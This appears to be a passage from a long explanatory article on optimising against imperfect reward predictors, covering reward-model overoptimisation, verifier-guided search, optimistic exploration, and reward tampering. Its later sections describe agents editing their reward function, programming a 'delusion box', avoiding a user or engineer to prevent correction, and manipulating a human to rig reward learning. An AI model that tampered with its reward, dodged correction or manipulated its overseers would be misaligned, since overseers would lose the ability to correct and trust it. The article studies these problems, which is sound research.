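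To score above 6, an excellent plan needs a true return above 6, which has a probability of about one in a billion. An ordinary plan needs an error of 5 to 7, which is roughly a million times more likely. As the threshold rises, the average true return of the plans above it approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but ordinary plans with a true return near 1 need the smallest errors, so they eventually make up most of the plans above the threshold.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since proposed a formal account of these effects that doesn't assume independence.

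Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in most cases, although the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

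This suggests that these reward models' errors are light-tailed, but the evidence is indirect. The tests measured scores, not errors, and covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why strong optimisation makes language models worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true value are dependent, so that the features which inflate the score also lower the true value.

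### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this decline systematically in 2022. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses.

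They then optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, a language model writes n responses and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, much as a planner selects among proposals. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score trains the language model itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

```
best-of-n:                R(d) = d (α − β d)
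reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d (α − β log d)
```

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is about 1.9 for 100 responses and 3.2 for 60,000. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, for example, the gain would peak at 0.6 with about 150 responses and fall to 0.4 by 60,000.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses, and it still held when they then tested it with up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend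 on the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes part of the shortfall in α to the regressional effect. That effect can't explain why the true reward eventually falls, because under the paper's formula for it, the true reward always rises with the score. The paper expects the extremal effect to be mainly responsible for β. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The experiments don't isolate the two effects, so this remains an interpretation.

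The gold model also limits what the results can show, because it resembles the proxies more than a person does and leaves out any gap between what human raters choose and what they want. The fitted best-of-n curve eventually falls without limit as n grows, so it can't hold for every n if the true reward has a minimum.

### More training data, more useful search

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If training used M comparisons, the search has a divergence of at most K, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the average gain satisfies:

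```
gain  ≤  σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

More search raises the limit only until K reaches the logarithm. After that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses. More data also helps slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts, they selected among up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gain. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, almost as much, so for that proxy the experiment is stronger evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. The rewards were not quite normally distributed, which suggests that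 the pattern doesn't depend closely on normality.

### When selection turns harmful

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the true reward can change as the number of samples, n, grows. It may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy accurate except in its top 5%, where higher scores meant lower true reward. From about 50 samples onwards, a softer selection rule gave 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Best-of-n should start to go wrong at roughly that point, because 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the top 5%.

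They also state a theorem that under best-of-n the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. If so, a designer who has passed the peak knows that further search can't help. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose responses are worth 1 if their proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000. The theorem does hold if the average true reward of responses with a given proxy score changes direction at most once as that score rises.

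*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also finds this problem in robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidates (N) grows, selection increasingly favours those with over-optimistic scores.

### Search guided by a verifier

Language models can also search one step at a time, as planners do. In Yu, Li and Wang's *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model writes several possible next steps of a solution. A verifier, a model that scores full or partial solutions, picks which to continue. The paper compares this with repeated sampling, where the model writes complete solutions without guidance. The measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct.

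On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, search guided by a verifier that judges individual steps led by more than 20 percentage points with one final solution, but was behind with 16 and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On the harder MATH problems, search guided by a verifier that predicts eventual success lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. On the hardest MATH problems, it trailed by 24 points when training had included problems of that difficulty and by 33 when it had not.

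In 77% to 89% of failed searches with that verifier, the model had written a promising partial solution at every step, but at some step the verifier discarded all the promising ones. This underrating is harmful because the search never returns to a discarded path. Generating more candidates at each step but retaining the same number also failed to help, and sometimes reduced coverage.

However, coverage makes repeated sampling look better than it is, because somebody without the answers still has to pick one of the 32 solutions, and a poor verifier would make mistakes in picking too. The guided search also kept improving as the number of final solutions grew, but more slowly than sampling did.

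Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested selecting a single answer from many and found that more search kept helping. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then judged each solution many times. The method chose the solution with the highest average verdict, using direct comparisons to settle near-ties.

| Benchmark | One solution | Most common of 200 answers | Best-scoring of 200 |
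|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and AIME has only 15 problems. On one problem, only one of 200 solutions was correct. It received a score of 98%, while the most common wrong answer, which appeared 124 times, received 36%.

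A larger pool gives the model more chances to write a correct solution, but it also gives the verifier more wrong ones to overrate. To isolate the second effect, Zhao and colleagues looked only at problems where the pool contained a correct answer, and left out those that majority voting solved. With the number of verdicts per solution fixed, accuracy still rose as the pool grew. They argue that this is because correct solutions vary in quality, and a larger pool is more likely to include a clear, rigorous one, which the verifier recognises more easily.

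The scoring method probably helped as well. No solution can score above 100%, so a wrong one can't win through an enormous error. Averaging up to 50 verdicts removes much of the random error, but not a mistake that the verifier makes every time. If the verifier reliably accepted a particular wrong solution, a larger pool would be more likely to contain it.

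## What happens when the prediction is inflated on purpose?

A planner tends not to try plans it underrates, so it may never correct the mistake. Designers sometimes inflate predictions on purpose to prevent this.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel that arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The lift gets the parcel there on time on 80% of trips and the ramp on 70%, but the robot has to learn this from experience. Only two of its first four lift trips are on time, so it estimates the lift's success rate at 50%. There is an 18% chance of a result this bad or worse. The ramp's average soon settles near 70%, and the robot takes the ramp from then on, earning an average of 0.1 less per trip than it would with the lift. More data doesn't correct its estimate for the lift, because all of the new data comes from the ramp.

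If the robot had overrated the lift instead, it would have taken the lift and corrected its estimate. Inflating the estimate of a little-tried option leads the robot to try it and discover an error that would otherwise last.

### A bonus that fades

The best-known method is the upper confidence bound, which Lai and Robbins proposed in 1985 for bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. In a common version, each option gets the score:

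```
average reward so far  +  √( 2 log t / N )
```

Here t is the total number of choices the learner has made, and N is how many times it has chosen this option. Suppose the robot has made 100 trips, 4 by lift and 96 by ramp. The lift scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02 and the ramp 0.7 + 0.31 = 1.01, so the robot tries the lift again.

The bonus measures how wrong the average could plausibly be. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a given N, the chance that an option's true average exceeds its score is at most 1/t⁴. Each new trial of an option shrinks its bonus, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The log t term slowly raises the bonus of a neglected option, so the robot eventually goes back to it, but less and less often.

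This is optimism about what the robot doesn't know, and it relies on the robot finding out. If the robot stops learning once it is deployed, the bonus never fades. The method also assumes that a bad trial costs only the reward lost on that trial. A robot that falls down the stairs on its first attempt gets no second one. (An optimistic robot planner that comes up later, in the discussion of remedies, suffered the most exploitation.)

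### Models that predict too little

A planner with a world model can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it fits its model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable, and then follows the best policy under that model. In 1974, before the upper confidence bound was introduced, Mandl proved that this works if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, because the data then distinguish the true model from the others whatever the planner does.

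Few interesting problems meet that condition. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that, without it, the planner is only guaranteed to settle on a model that correctly predicts the results of its own policy. The model may be wrong about any action the planner has stopped taking.

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a way out by noticing that this error has a direction. Write J(θ, π) for the average reward per step that policy π would earn if model θ were true, and J\*(θ) for the highest such average. Let p be the real world, θ the model the planner settles on and π the policy it follows. Then:

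```
J*(θ)  =  J(θ, π)  =  J(p, π)  ≤  J*(p)
```

The first equality holds because π is the best policy under θ. The second holds because θ correctly predicts the results of π. The last step holds because no policy can beat the best one in the real world. So a planner gets stuck only when its model predicts too little reward or the right amount.

Kumar and Becker's remedy is to tilt the fit the other way. In the additive form that Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, use, the planner picks the model with the highest value of:

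```
log-likelihood of the data under θ  +  α(t) · J*(θ)
```

The weight α(t) has to grow without limit as t, the number of steps, increases, but α(t)/t has to shrink to zero.

### Why the weight must grow, but slowly

Suppose the robot considers two models, both of which give the ramp a 70% chance of success. The hopeful model gives the lift an 80% chance, and the gloomy one gives it 50%. After two successes in four lift trips, the log-likelihood is −3.67 under the hopeful model and −2.77 under the gloomy one, so the gloomy model fits better by 0.89. Ramp trips don't change this difference, because both models predict them equally well.

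The hopeful model predicts a best average of 0.8 and the gloomy one 0.7, so the bias gives the hopeful model an advantage of 0.1 × α(t). The hopeful model overtakes the gloomy one when α(t) passes 8.9. If the designers fix α at 5, it never overtakes and the robot stays on the ramp, but if they use α(t) = 2 log t, it overtakes on trip 87 and the robot tries the lift again.

If the lift really succeeds 80% of the time, each trip by lift now adds an average of 0.19 to the hopeful model's log-likelihood relative to the gloomy one's. Before long, the data alone favour the hopeful model.

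Suppose instead that the gloomy model is right. Each lift trip then adds 0.22 on average to the gloomy model's lead. After 10,000 trips the bias is 0.1 × 2 × log 10,000 = 1.84, and about 8 lift trips outweigh it. After a million trips it takes about 12. The robot keeps checking the lift now and then, losing 0.2 each time, but the share of trips it wastes this way shrinks towards zero.

This would fail if the weight grew as fast as the data. With α(t) = t, the bias grows by 0.1 on every trip, but only lift trips provide evidence against it. The two balance when the robot takes the lift on about 45% of its trips, and it keeps doing so forever. With α(t) = 3t, the bias grows by 0.3 per trip, which is more than the evidence from a lift trip can offset, so the robot takes the lift, the worse route, every time.

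The general proof uses the two conditions on α separately. Because α(t)/t shrinks to zero, the bias becomes negligible beside the likelihood, as *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) puts it, so the planner still settles on a model that correctly predicts the results of its own policy. Because α(t) grows without limit, the planner can't settle on a model that predicts less than the true best average. Luck can give such a model only a limited lead in likelihood over the true one, at least if there are finitely many candidates, and the growing bias eventually exceeds any fixed lead. The chain then closes on itself:

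```
J*(p)  ≤  J*(θ)  =  J(θ, π)  =  J(p, π)  ≤  J*(p)
```

The upper and lower bounds are equal, so everything between them has the same value, and π earns the best possible average reward in the real world. The bias is strong enough to determine where the planner looks next, but what the planner observes there outweighs it.

The argument requires the true model of the world, p, to be among the candidate models. If every candidate is wrong somewhere, the bias can't favour the true model, and the first step of the argument fails.

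### What the guarantee costs

Kumar and Becker's result concerns average reward over an infinite period, which is unaffected by any loss that grows more slowly than time. A planner could lose a million units of reward early on and still count as optimal. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) prove a much stronger result in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner refits its biased model at the start of episodes that double in length, and its total regret over T steps grows only in proportion to log T. In their simulations, it also beat two standard methods, UCRL2 and Thompson sampling.

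The assumptions are demanding. The planner must be given in advance which transitions are impossible and the smallest probability of any other transition. Setting the weight also requires knowing the gap between the best and second-best policies. And every policy must lead from any state to any other in finite average time, which rules out traps like the stairs.

The weight in the theorem is also very large. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a smallest probability of 0.05 and a gap of 0.1, the formula of Mete and colleagues requires α(t) to be over 6.5 million after a million steps. The weight grows more slowly than the number of observations, but at that point it's still more than six times as large.

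The bandit case shows how the two kinds of bonus compare. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, prove that for normally distributed rewards the biased fit reduces to a simple score, the option's average reward plus α(t)/(2N). After 10,000 choices, with α(t) = 2 log t, the bonuses are:

| Times tried (N) | Upper confidence bound | Reward bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
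| 100 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.009 |

The reward bias fades faster, in proportion to 1/N, so the robot takes the ramp less often once it has good evidence that the lift is better, but it is also less protected against a long run of bad luck. To guarantee regret proportional to log T, Liu, Hsieh and colleagues need α(t) to be at least 256σ²/Δ times log t, where σ bounds the noise in the rewards and Δ is the gap between the best two options. For the lift and the ramp, σ is at most 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, so the factor is 640 instead of 2. The guaranteed limit on regret is then about 1,280 log T. Even by always taking the ramp, the robot could lose at most 0.1T, and the guaranteed limit is not lower than that until about 150,000 trips.

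They also give versions that estimate the gap while running, and report regret competitive with the best methods in experiments. Later work applies the same principle to larger problems. For example, *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (2023) extends it to decision problems with discounted rewards. The idea seems to work well in practice with much smaller weights than the proofs require, but the proofs don't cover those weights.

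### Planning by assuming success

An uncertainty bonus fades because it measures ignorance, and data reduce ignorance. Some planners are optimistic about chance itself, which data can't reduce.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a method that treats planning as a probability problem. The designer adds an imaginary event to each step, "this step went optimally", whose probability rises exponentially with the step's reward. The planner then assumes that every step goes optimally and infers which actions it probably took.

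If actions have certain results, this works well. The inferred probability of a course of events is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the best plan is also the most probable. When chance plays a part, the planner in effect gives an action with random reward R the score:

```
α log E[ exp(R/α) ]
```

Here α is a temperature, unrelated to the weight in the previous sections, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The exponential makes the best outcomes dominate the average, even if they are unlikely.

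Suppose the planner can have a certain 1 or a 10% chance of 4. The gamble is worth 0.4 on average, so the planner should take the 1. The certain option scores 1 at every temperature, and the gamble scores as follows:

| Temperature α | Score of the gamble | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.77 | gamble |
| 1 | 1.85 | gamble |
| 2 | 0.99 | certain 1 |
| 10 | 0.48 | certain 1 |

At a temperature of α = 1, for example, e⁴ is 54.6, the average of the exponentials is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 54.6 = 6.36, and its logarithm is 1.85. The choice changes at about α = 1.97. When α is high, the score is close to the average reward plus the variance divided by 2α, so risk raises the score.

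This planner's model correctly gives the gamble a 10% chance of winning. But the planner assumes success, and success after taking the gamble probably means that the gamble paid off. At α = 1, it infers an 86% chance of winning. Levine attributes the error to the planner's assumption that it can control the dynamics of the world as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. With an 86% chance of a reward of 4, the gamble would be worth 3.43. Subtracting the penalty of 1.58 leaves 1.85.

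The planner would keep choosing the gamble even over a thousand plays, losing 0.6 on average each time, because its model was right from the start and more experience would not correct the choice.

In a world without chance, lowering the temperature brings such a planner closer to always choosing the best plan. In the lottery, it makes the planner more reckless, because the score approaches 4, the best possible outcome. Planners that blend proposals using exponential weights, as Bakshi and Bose's does, would have the same problem if they simulated each proposal only once in a world with chance. Proposals that got lucky in the simulation would receive most of the weight.

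Levine solves this by holding the dynamics fixed, so the planner may infer its actions from the assumption of success but must use the true probabilities for everything else. The score of an action then contains the ordinary average over outcomes, so the gamble scores 0.4. The planner still chooses with some randomness. It takes the gamble 35% of the time at α = 1 but only 0.2% of the time at α = 0.1, so a lower temperature again means better choices.

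### Optimism that people enjoy

An inflated forecast may have some value of its own for people, because looking forward to something is pleasant. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) builds an economic model on this idea. A person in the model acts on their beliefs about the chances of various outcomes, and those beliefs are the ones that maximise their well-being over time. Well-being includes both the pleasure of anticipation and what really happens, weighted equally in the two-period version.

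They argue that a small optimistic bias usually brings a gain in anticipation proportional to the bias, while the loss from worse decisions is proportional only to its square. The loss is small because the true return is flat at its peak, as in the earlier example of the robot's speed.

A simple case of their model shows the sizes. Suppose a person can stake part of their savings on an investment that returns double the stake with a 60% chance and nothing otherwise, and values final wealth by its logarithm. Someone who knows the odds stakes 20% of their savings. More optimistic people do the following, with gains and losses measured on the logarithmic scale:

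| Believed chance | Share staked | Gain in anticipation | Loss in real prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 22% | 0.0043 | 0.0002 |
| 65% | 30% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| 82% | 65% | 0.208 | 0.138 |

At a bias of one percentage point, the gain is about 20 times the loss, but at five points it is only about five times the loss. The gain and the loss grow equally fast at a belief of about 82%, so well-being is highest there. That bias is large enough to leave the person's real prospects worse than if they had staked nothing, and about as bad as losing 11% of their savings for certain.

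In Brunnermeier and Parker's example of a market, people who start out identical end up with different beliefs, all of them wrong. A risky asset does well 75% of the time. In equilibrium, 78% of people believe the chance is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it.

The argument depends on counting anticipation as part of well-being. Brunnermeier and Parker stress that the beliefs are never distorted in order to improve actions, and that any change in actions caused by the distortion lowers well-being. So if a delivery robot's designers care only about parcels, optimism worsens its choices and brings no benefit. The loss is guaranteed to be small only where the choice varies smoothly, not where the robot chooses between separate plans.

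The optimal bias can also lose the person money when the odds are long. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that if the person's utility has no upper limit, and an asset offers a small enough chance of a large enough gain, the person will overestimate that chance and invest, even though the asset loses money on average. This person buys lottery tickets because they enjoy dreaming about winning, while the planner that assumes success buys them because its scoring rule overweights the jackpot.

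### Biased values for a noisy chooser

There is one case in which distorted values do improve decisions, without any reward for anticipation. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, simulated learners that choose repeatedly between two options, each paying 1 with some fixed or changing probability. After each choice the learner sees what both options paid, and moves its estimate V of each option part of the way towards the payoff:

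```
V  ←  V + (learning rate) · (payoff − V)
```

A learner with confirmation bias uses a higher learning rate for results that support its choice than for results that go against it. A good result for the option it took supports its choice, and so does a bad result for the other option.

A temperature parameter controls how much noise there is in the learners' choices. Lefebvre and colleagues compared the best biased learner with one that averages all the payoffs it has seen, which is the best method when there is no noise and the probabilities are fixed. Over 1,024 trials with fixed probabilities, the biased learner earned about 0.2% less than the averaging learner at a temperature of 0, but 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

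The bias helps by widening the gap between the learner's estimates of the two options. When the options gave a reward with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, a moderately biased learner came to value the better one at about 0.8 and underrated the worse one. At a temperature of 0.3, the learner chooses the better option 73% of the time when the estimates differ by 0.3, and 88% of the time when they differ by 0.6.

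Widening the gap between scores works like lowering the temperature. The bias therefore compensates for noise that a designer might be able to remove directly, and it doesn't help a planner that always chooses the option with the highest score. It also gives no advantage when there is so much noise that choices are almost random, or in the very shortest runs.

Too much bias makes the learner defend its own mistakes. If the worse option happens to lead early on, the learner chooses it, gives its successes extra weight and discounts the better option's successes. Write b for the ratio of the two learning rates, and p₊ and p₋ for the payoff probabilities of the better and worse options. For a learner that chooses without noise, Lefebvre and colleagues show that a stable false belief becomes possible when b exceeds:

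```
b_crit = √[ (1/p₋ − 1) / (1/p₊ − 1) ]
```

The critical ratio is 9 for options at 0.9 and 0.1, but only 1.3 for the lift and the ramp, at 0.8 and 0.7. The bias is therefore most dangerous when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a mistake loses the least reward. For options at 0.65 and 0.35, the critical ratio is 1.86. The moderately biased learner exceeded this, with a ratio of 2.3, but still chose better than the unbiased one, probably because a run of luck can correct a learner's false belief. A learner with a ratio of 9 often kept its false belief, and its average reward was low.

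The result also depends on the learner seeing both payoffs. Earlier work by Cazé and van der Meer found that when a learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose, as the delivery robot does, an optimistic bias helps for some payoff probabilities and a pessimistic bias for others. The biased values are also good only for ranking these two options. A learner that values the better option at 0.8, when it is really worth 0.65, would choose it over a guaranteed 0.75.

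Lefebvre and colleagues also compared their simulations with data from an earlier experiment on people. Most participants' estimated learning rates were close to the combinations that earned the most, given how noisily each person chose. This fits the idea that the bias helps people, but doesn't establish that it exists for that reason.

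## What if the planner can influence its own reward predictor?

A learner with confirmation bias shifts its own estimates through the options it chooses, but it doesn't choose them for that purpose. A planner that can foresee how its actions will change its reward predictor might choose actions in order to change it. Whether it gains anything by doing so depends on which reward function it uses to score future outcomes.

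### Two ways to score the future

Suppose the delivery robot has time for only one of two actions. It can take the lift and hand over the parcel, which is worth 10. Or it can go to the computer that runs its reward function and edit the function to return 100 whatever happens. The parcel then stays undelivered, which is worth 0.

| Action | Score by the present function | Signal the robot will receive |
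|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 10 | 10 |
| Edit the reward function | 0 | 100 |

A planner that can edit its own reward function will do so if it chooses plans by forecasting its future reward signal, whereas a planner that scores imagined futures with its present reward function will deliver the parcel.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in a single index. Write sₜ for the state at step t and Rₜ for the reward function in use at that step. A planner choosing at step k can maximise either of these sums over future steps:

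```
Σ Rₖ(sₜ)      the function in use now
Σ Rₜ(sₜ)      the function in use when each state arrives
```

The robot's actions can change Rₜ but not Rₖ, which is already fixed when it chooses.

The planning loop described at the start uses the first sum, but this protection can fail if its reward model learns from the signal. Suppose the robot once edits the function by accident and receives 100. Its reward model learns to predict 100 for that action, and from then on the present function also favours tampering.

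### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what ideal learners with unlimited computing power would do if they could control their own inputs. In their model, every observation passes through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can program it at every step.

An agent that maximises its reward signal programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum. It may not know at first that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to that, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Then:

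```
value of using the box:       at least  p · 1
value of leaving it alone:    at most   p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1
```

The first line exceeds the second when p is above 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that normally earns half the maximum reward therefore uses the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that normally earns 90% of the maximum uses it by the time it is 91% sure. Both may start sooner, because the second line uses the maximum possible reward for the case where there is no box.

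Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. One has a goal defined by what it observes, so it would program the box to show that the goal has been met. The other earns reward for predicting its observations, so it would use the box to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment would not use the box constantly, because it would learn little from a program it wrote itself.

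The reward-maximising agent needs to replace only the reward part of its observations, so it can still watch the world. It has a reason to keep watching if something in the world could alter its code and end its supply of reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

### Planning with the present function

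A planner that scores future outcomes with its current reward function has no incentive to edit that function for a higher signal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this approach current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

They illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and 1. The best policies under three designs are:

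| What the planner maximises | Effect on the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| The future signal | sets both rewards to 1 | rocks and diamonds |
| The present function, allowing for later changes to its own behaviour | avoids the user and the tiles | rocks |
| The present function, ignoring such changes | neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | diamonds |

The planner in the second row predicts that it would start collecting diamonds after a correction. That future scores poorly under its current function, so the planner avoids the user. The planner in the third row plans as if its current function would determine all its later actions, so it has no reason to interfere with corrections.

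The delivery robot shows how much reward a planner could lose through this avoidance. Its faulty predictor correctly scores the lift at 10 but scores the lobby at 11, when it is really worth 3. An engineer offers to repair the predictor before the next 100 deliveries. The repair would raise the robot's real total from 300 to 1,000, but by the faulty predictor's scores it would lower the total from 1,100 to 1,000. A robot that allows for later changes to its predictor would therefore accept any detour that loses less than 100, by the same scores, to avoid the engineer.

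A robot that ignores later changes would let the engineer make the repair, but until then it would keep leaving parcels in the lobby. It would also have no incentive to protect a good reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to be able to correct it, and that specifying a good reward function remains an open problem.

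Their guarantees also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

A planner can also get a falsely high score from its present reward function without editing it. If the function takes camera images as input, the robot could tape a photograph of a delivered parcel over its lens and score 10. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposed remedy, which is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. After taping up the photograph, the robot would still believe that the parcel was on its tray, so the photograph would not earn it the reward. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly; otherwise the planner may exploit the errors.

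### Rigged learning

Designers could instead have a robot learn its reward function from people as it works, which gives it a reason to accept correction. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes how this can go wrong with a household robot. A human is supposed to set a switch that determines whether the robot earns reward for tidying or for cooking. Suppose tidying can earn 4 and cooking 10. A robot that maximises whichever reward the switch selects will set the switch to "cook" itself, or manipulate the human into doing so. Armstrong first called this biased learning and later rigging.

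His post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a precise definition. After a history h of actions and observations, the learning process assigns each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). The process is unbiased if the average of this probability over possible histories,

```
E[ P(R | h) ]   when the agent follows policy π,
```

is the same for every policy π. If the human has already decided between tidying and cooking, and the robot can only find out which, the process is unbiased. Asking may move the robot's probability of "cook" from 50% to 0 or 100%, but before it asks, the average of those results is still 50%.

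With a biased process, the agent may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might be learning. Armstrong's example has two actions and two candidate functions:

| | Action a₀ | Action a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under R₀ | 2 | 3 |
| Reward under R₁ | 0 | 1 |

Action a₁ earns 1 more than a₀ under both R₀ and R₁. But suppose that taking a₀ makes R₀ the correct reward function and taking a₁ makes R₁ correct. The agent then expects 2 from a₀ and 1 from a₁, so it takes a₀.

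A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* restates this with a robot that can either give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it learns from the person's ecstasy that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is worth more in both cases, but the robot gives the heroin because it compares the value each action would have after being taken, which is 5 for giving and 1 for asking.

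The commenter suggests that the agent should choose actions using its current estimate of the reward and update only afterwards. This works in Armstrong's example. If the agent gives both functions equal weight, a₀ scores 1 and a₁ scores 2, so it takes a₁.

However, a planner that scores whole futures by its current estimate may assign no value to learning. In another case from Armstrong's post, doing nothing earns 0 under both possible reward functions. The agent could instead find out which function is correct and pursue it, earning 1 under that function and −2 under the other. The current estimate averages these to −0.5, so the planner does nothing, even though finding out first is certain to earn 1 under the correct function. To value the information, the planner has to consider what its reward function will be later, which also gives it a reason to rig a biased learning process.

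### Is a slightly biased process only slightly bad?

The margin argument bounds the agent's loss when each plan's outcome is certain. Suppose an unbiased process would give R₀ a probability of p, and the agent's choice of plan can shift this by at most δ in either direction. If R₀ and R₁ never differ by more than G on the same plan, the shift changes any plan's score by at most δG. The agent therefore loses at most 2δG, measured with the unshifted probabilities.

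In Armstrong's example, G is 2. When p is 50%, a₁ is better by 1, so the agent takes it whenever δ is below 25 percentage points. If a₀ leads to R₀ 60% of the time and a₁ leads to R₀ 40% of the time, a₀ scores 1.2 and a₁ scores 1.8, so the agent still takes a₁ and the bias does no harm.

The same bias matters more if one candidate function offers much larger rewards. For the household robot, raising the probability of "cook" by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (10 − 4) = 0.06. If cooking could earn 1,000, the same shift would be worth about 10, more than twice the value of tidying. Multiplying a reward function by 100 doesn't change which plan it ranks highest, but it greatly increases the planner's incentive to rig the learning process in that function's favour.

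Small shifts can also add up, as per-step errors do in a long rollout. If each conversation with the human can move the probability by one percentage point, 50 conversations could take it from 50% to certainty. The limit δ therefore has to cover the combined effect of all the actions a policy can take, which a test of single actions would miss.

When outcomes are random, an agent can still manipulate a reward-learning process that has zero bias. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) describes a chess-playing agent whose colour depends on a coin toss. It normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unbiased. But the agent swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

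Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the correct reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. They compare this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which earns 10, or a doctor, which earns 1:

- If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
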